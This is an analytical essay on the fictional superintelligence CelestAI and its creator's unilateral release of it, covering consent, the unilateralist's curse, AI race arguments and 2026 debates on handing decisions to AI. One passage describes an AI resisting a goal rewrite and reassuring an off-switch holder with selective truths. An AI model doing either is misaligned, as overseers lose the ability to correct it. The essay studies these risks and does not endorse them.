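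**A longer closed trial** looks more practical. Hanna was already running one and could have continued it by withholding the manuals and paying for the servers. Thirty ponies needed six servers each, and a company with tens of millions of dollars could probably have paid for all 180 for a while. She could have told CelestAI to get players to agree to something harmless, such as giving up a favourite possession, and watched how it persuaded them. If it wore them down or tricked them, she would have known that the consent rule was too weak before anybody's body depended on it.

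Such a trial could not have shown her what CelestAI would do in another galaxy. It would have needed a CelestAI that was slow enough for her to follow and didn't behave better because she was watching. Above all, it would have needed time, which the Defense Department might not have given her.

**A system that accepts correction** would have dealt with the widest range of mistakes, including unforeseen ones, but it was the hardest to build. If CelestAI expects a score of 100 if it keeps its goal and 40, by that same goal, if Hanna rewrites it, it will try to prevent the rewrite. Hanna could make it indifferent to being rewritten by adding a bonus of 60 for being corrected. With a larger bonus, CelestAI would gain by provoking a correction, and with a smaller one it would gain by resisting. Hanna would have had to keep the bonus exactly equal to the difference between the two scores as they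 changed.

Hanna would also have needed someone fit to use the off switch. CelestAI could leave the switch alone and persuade its holder, using only true statements, that all was well. The holder would have to stay out of Equestria, because nobody there can check what CelestAI reports about the outside world. Hanna did not meet this condition, since she emigrated.

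## One developer deciding for everyone

Even if CelestAI's world is good, and better than anything a rival would have built, Hanna might still have had no right to choose it for seven billion people. Someone who breaks into a house and redecorates it beautifully has still acted without permission, even if the owner later likes the result.

### Readers' verdicts on the outcome

Gwern found readers evenly split over whether the novella's world is a utopia or a dystopia. Gwern's *MLP* gives a typical reaction that fits neither camp, which is that this world would be hell but is better than ours. A reader can hold both opinions by comparing Equestria first with an ideal world and then with the present one. Some readers on LessWrong don't think Equestria is the best possible world, but would choose it over the present one because they would have to give up comparatively little that they value.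 jbash made the more modest claim that the likely alternatives may well be worse.

Equestria compares most favourably with the present for people whose lives are bad. TV Tropes mentions Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her. She runs away to an Equestria Experience centre and becomes a pegasus filly called Almond Tart, and she would probably not see her new life as a horror story.

Readers who do see horror mostly focus on those outside Equestria. Contributors to TV Tropes' page of readers' reactions wonder what it was like to stay behind and watch civilization collapse, and what inhabited planets had to endure when CelestAI arrived. Eldraeverse also finds horror inside Equestria, because CelestAI creates conscious beings to satisfy other people's values without first checking that those values are sane or ethical. Each emigrant lives in a "shard", a private part of Equestria that CelestAI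 fills with ponies designed for that person. Lars's shard has nearly a hundred mares to every stallion, and they are happy about it because CelestAI designed them to be.

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust contentment that CelestAI arranged. Judged only by its residents' satisfaction, Equestria is close to perfect. But CelestAI shapes the residents' minds, so it could get them to report being nearly as satisfied in a much worse place.

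*Veritas Vos Liberabit*, a later story by another writer (Skyros, 2015), shows the difficulty. It follows Ryan Szilard, an AI researcher who worries that Hofvarpnir is working on a general AI. By the last chapter Ryan has emigrated and is a pegasus called Mistral, newly married and about to set off on an airship he helped build. Luna asks whether it bothers him that ponies use words like "zeppelin", whose history lies in a world that no longer exists. He admits he still thinks about it now and then, but says such worries feel more and more like abstract philosophy.

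However, he and Crystal Seed can no longer really be friends, because she has had CelestAI expand her working memory from about seven items to about seventy. He finds even this parting satisfying. In the comments, Skyros calls CelestAI very nearly omnibenevolent.

Ryan is the kind of person Hanna ought to have consulted, an outside expert who was already suspicious. His happiness as Mistral doesn't show that his suspicions were wrong, since he lost interest in them while living in CelestAI's care. It also doesn't give Hanna permission after the fact, because Ryan never gave it when he was a researcher and Mistral can't give it on his behalf.

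### Whether Hanna had the authority

The philosopher A. John Simmons argues in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) that one can justify a state by showing that it is a good thing to have, but its right to rule particular people depends on its dealings with them. Similarly, a shop can be excellent and still have no claim on a passer-by's money. Even a complete proof that Equestria is wonderful would only justify it in Simmons's sense, without establishing a right to rule anyone.

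Everyone who emigrates says yes, as CelestAI's consent rule requires, but that isn't consent to Hanna's decision to release CelestAI. Suppose Hanna had written the rule perfectly, so that CelestAI asked each person once, while they were sober and fully informed. Each emigrant would still have agreed only to their own upload, not to everyone else's or to the release that made the uploads possible.

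The release also changed what people were choosing between. By the time Lars's fortune is losing its value, the alternative to Equestria is a world that is running out of people to do its necessary work. Because of Hanna's decision, nobody can choose the old world with its inhabitants still in it. The last man on Earth can still refuse, but only by living alone. Rachel's case raises a different problem, because in most countries a court would decide whether to take a child from an abusive parent, and it would hear from more than one side. CelestAI needs only the child's consent. It may well have reached the right answer, but Hanna had replaced the courts without asking anyone who relied on them.

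Hanna's defender can appeal to the emergency, but that justifies at most a rescue. A passer-by may drag an unconscious driver out of a burning car without asking, and perhaps Hanna may do something similar for a species that doesn't know it is in danger. The passer-by may not then choose where the driver will live, still less in what body. If the emergency was the prospect of a hostile AI, it ended when CelestAI had made itself secure against rivals, and Hanna had made no provision for handing any decision back.

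The Defense Department, the competitor Hanna fears most, has a much better claim than Hofvarpnir to decide for Americans, because it answers to an elected government while Hofvarpnir answers to its owner. Hanna objects that the department doesn't understand what it is handling. That may be true, but it is an argument about competence, and people have used that argument to excuse many seizures of power. The department's claim is also limited, because people outside the United States didn't elect the government it answers to, and even Americans have no say in a secret project.

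In 2011 there was no world body that Hanna could ask to approve a superintelligence. That excuses her for not getting full authorisation, but it doesn't explain why she told nobody.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even readers who care only about outcomes have a reason to dislike unilateral decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can do something that affects them all. In one example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. The planet gets the policy of the most optimistic country, which is quite likely to be the mistaken one.

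Suppose five developers can each release a superintelligent AI, and that release would in fact be a disaster. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, so the chance that at least one releases is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Nobody in this group is reckless. Each of them is right nine times out of ten, and the world still has a 41 per cent chance of disaster. To bring that down to 10 per cent, each developer would have to cut their own chance of error to about 2 per cent. (The errors would not be fully independent in practice. If everyone learned the subject from Hanna's papers, they would tend to make her mistakes together, and the total would fall somewhere between 10 and 41 per cent.)

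A developer can also treat the other developers' caution as evidence. Suppose release is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and each of the five developers judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. If one thinks it safe and four think it unsafe, the odds are 729 to 1 that the four are right. Hanna doesn't know what other experts would conclude, but she could ask them.

Physicists faced a version of the problem in 1939. Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret from Germany, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and that was enough to defeat the plan for all of them.

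Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The actors can talk and pool their information. If they can't, each can privately allow for the curse and demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Or they can defer to a shared rule or institution, even when they disagree with the result. Hanna comes closest to the private remedy because she distrusts her own confidence, but she acts on it anyway.

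The curse also supports her race argument, because it gives her a reason to expect that somebody will release an AI even if every developer is careful. But the other developers can reason the same way about her. If each releases early because one of the others might, together they cause the outcome they all feared.

But waiting for agreement can be fatal too. Suppose release is the right decision, all five developers must agree to it, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 41 per cent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg accept this and apply their principle to lone vetoes as well as lone actions.

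Hanna didn't need unanimity, though. If the five decide by majority, at least three have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is under 1 per cent in either direction. She also had time to ask others. If a rival has a 10 per cent chance of winning in any given year, a month's delay adds about a 0.9 per cent chance of losing the race. That is a small risk to take so that several good researchers can read the code everybody's life will depend on, and one of them might have asked how CelestAI would treat aliens.

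The need for secrecy is a better objection to consulting other experts. Explaining CelestAI to them would have shown them that such an AI was possible and roughly how to build it, and one of them might have told the Defense Department. Hanna could have reduced this risk by choosing a few people she trusted and showing them only the goal and the restrictions. Their approval would have made a mistake less likely, but it would not have given her the right to decide for everyone, because a few programmers have no more authority over humanity than one does.

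### Developers who argue from competition

Real developers make arguments much like Hanna's. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was almost certainly going to happen anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. They and others founded OpenAI that year. Several of its staff later left and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic describes its work as a calculated bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier.

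Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, makes a recent version of this argument in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company working on AI that improves itself, as CelestAI does to gain its power. He believes the benefits, such as cures for all diseases, will probably outweigh the risks. He also thinks humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He expects the same methods to help with safety, since he and his colleagues have used them to automatically search for a model's failures and patch them.

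Clune doesn't mention Hanna. He has been more open than she was, publishing his reasons and advising governments on the risks. He also doesn't claim that the first developer to succeed will decide the future. Without that claim, his argument from inevitability is weaker than it seems. Even if advanced AI is inevitable, it could arrive ten years later if fewer talented people work on it, and those years might be useful. His first reason, that curing diseases is worth risking a catastrophe, raises the same problem of authority as Hanna's decision, because most of the people who would bear the risk have had no part in the decision.

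A commenter on *When AI builds itself*, an essay from the Anthropic Institute, set out when joining such a race lowers the danger. The company's advantage in safety has to outweigh the extra speed that its presence brings to the whole industry. One can write this down. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if some other company builds the decisive AI, *s* the chance if the careful company does, *w* the careful company's chance of getting there first, and *a* the risk added by making everyone hurry. Without the careful company the danger is *r*. With it, the danger is *ws* + (1 − *w*)*r* + *a*. Joining therefore helps only if

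*w*(*r* − *s*) > *a*

Suppose the careful company has a one-in-four chance of winning, and its winning would cut the risk from 30 to 15 per cent. Joining is worthwhile if the added hurry raises the risk by less than 3.75 percentage points. If the company overestimates its own safety and its true risk is 25 per cent, that limit falls to 1.25 points. Companies are not well placed to estimate their own risk, and several can believe they are the safest when at most one of them is.

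This condition is easier for Hanna to meet than for a real company. She had very nearly won the race when she released CelestAI, and winning ended it, so her release could hardly make anyone else hurry. A company that enters the race today may make its competitors work faster for years without ever getting ahead of them.

*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes roughly this complaint. It argues that these researchers sped up AI development considerably while offering flawed safety rationales for doing so. The post is openly one-sided. A defender can reply that the investors' money and most of the researchers would have gone to other companies, in which case *a* is small. Neither side can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so estimating *a* is largely a matter of judgement.

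Other critics doubt that the race has the structure its participants assume. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the usual argument as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. For example, a developer might score 3 if both sides wait, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 1 if only the other side races. Racing then scores higher whatever the other side does. But if a rushed AI is likely to escape its maker's control, racing alone might be worth only 2, and waiting is better as long as the other side also waits. AI Impacts, a research group, argues more generally that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer.

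Under the second set of scores, the developers need a way to assure each other that they are waiting. Hanna never finds out whether the Defense Department would have stopped if she had. She keeps her project secret, so the department can't respond if she holds back.

Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, proposes that developers adopt rules that would be good for anyone in a similar position, instead of relying on their own judgement case by case. The rules should limit the damage if the developer is wrong and help them tell whether racing first is the best path or a "hubristic self-delusion". Such rules suit Hanna's problem because her reasoning would seem the same to her whether or not it was sound. The rule she followed was roughly that an expert who feels sure and fears a rival may release an AI, and the programmer who accidentally made the smile AI might also have satisfied it.

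### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the question of who should decide became a public quarrel. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box", a phrase that also fits CelestAI's Equestria. According to the report, some people at Anthropic believed that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reported the opposing views of Alexandr Wang of Meta, who warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman, who warned against a loss of "agency and control".

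Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and argued that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.

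Hanna's decision violates Amodei's principle. She gave up everybody's self-determination for security against a worse AI, without any democratic process. The principle is hard for real companies to meet too. A developer who builds a dangerous technology because others will build it anyway is also acting for security before the public has agreed to the risk, though so far on a much smaller scale.

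According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks more autonomy is often desirable for particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from end to end. Hanna's case shows how this sensible distinction can fail. She never appoints CelestAI to govern anyone. She gives it a game to run and some processor manuals so it can speed up its own code, and it ends up governing because of what it becomes while doing those tasks.

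Software therefore deserves the most caution of the items on Amodei's list. The Straits Times reported that Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of Anthropic's codebase in September and speeding up work on the next model. Amodei said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. Such a limit would have stopped Hanna from giving CelestAI the manuals.

### Where the comparison breaks down

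Hanna makes one release and can never take it back. Today several companies compete to build the most capable models, and each releases a new one every few months. A company can usually change or withdraw a model that behaves badly, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), copies survive. Repeated releases let other people object between decisions. They also let a developer make a very large change in small steps, none of which seems to need anyone's permission.

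Outsiders can also see more than Lars and Peterson could. Independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, test new models and publish their findings. An evaluator might well have questioned CelestAI's reply about computing power. But evaluators generally depend on the companies for access. Their review, like that of Hanna's hypothetical colleagues, can catch errors, but their approval gives a company no authority over the people its models affect.

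Governments have a better claim to that authority, and they know that these companies exist. The European Union already imposes legal duties on the makers of the most capable models. Developers can also ask for limits that apply to all of them, which Hanna could not have done without revealing CelestAI. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported in September that the industry was split over calls for a coordinated slowdown, amid growing concern about AI evading human control. People who believe developers are in a race doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement to slow down. If they are right, each company still has Hanna's reason for hurrying, though it cannot use her excuse that there was nobody to ask.
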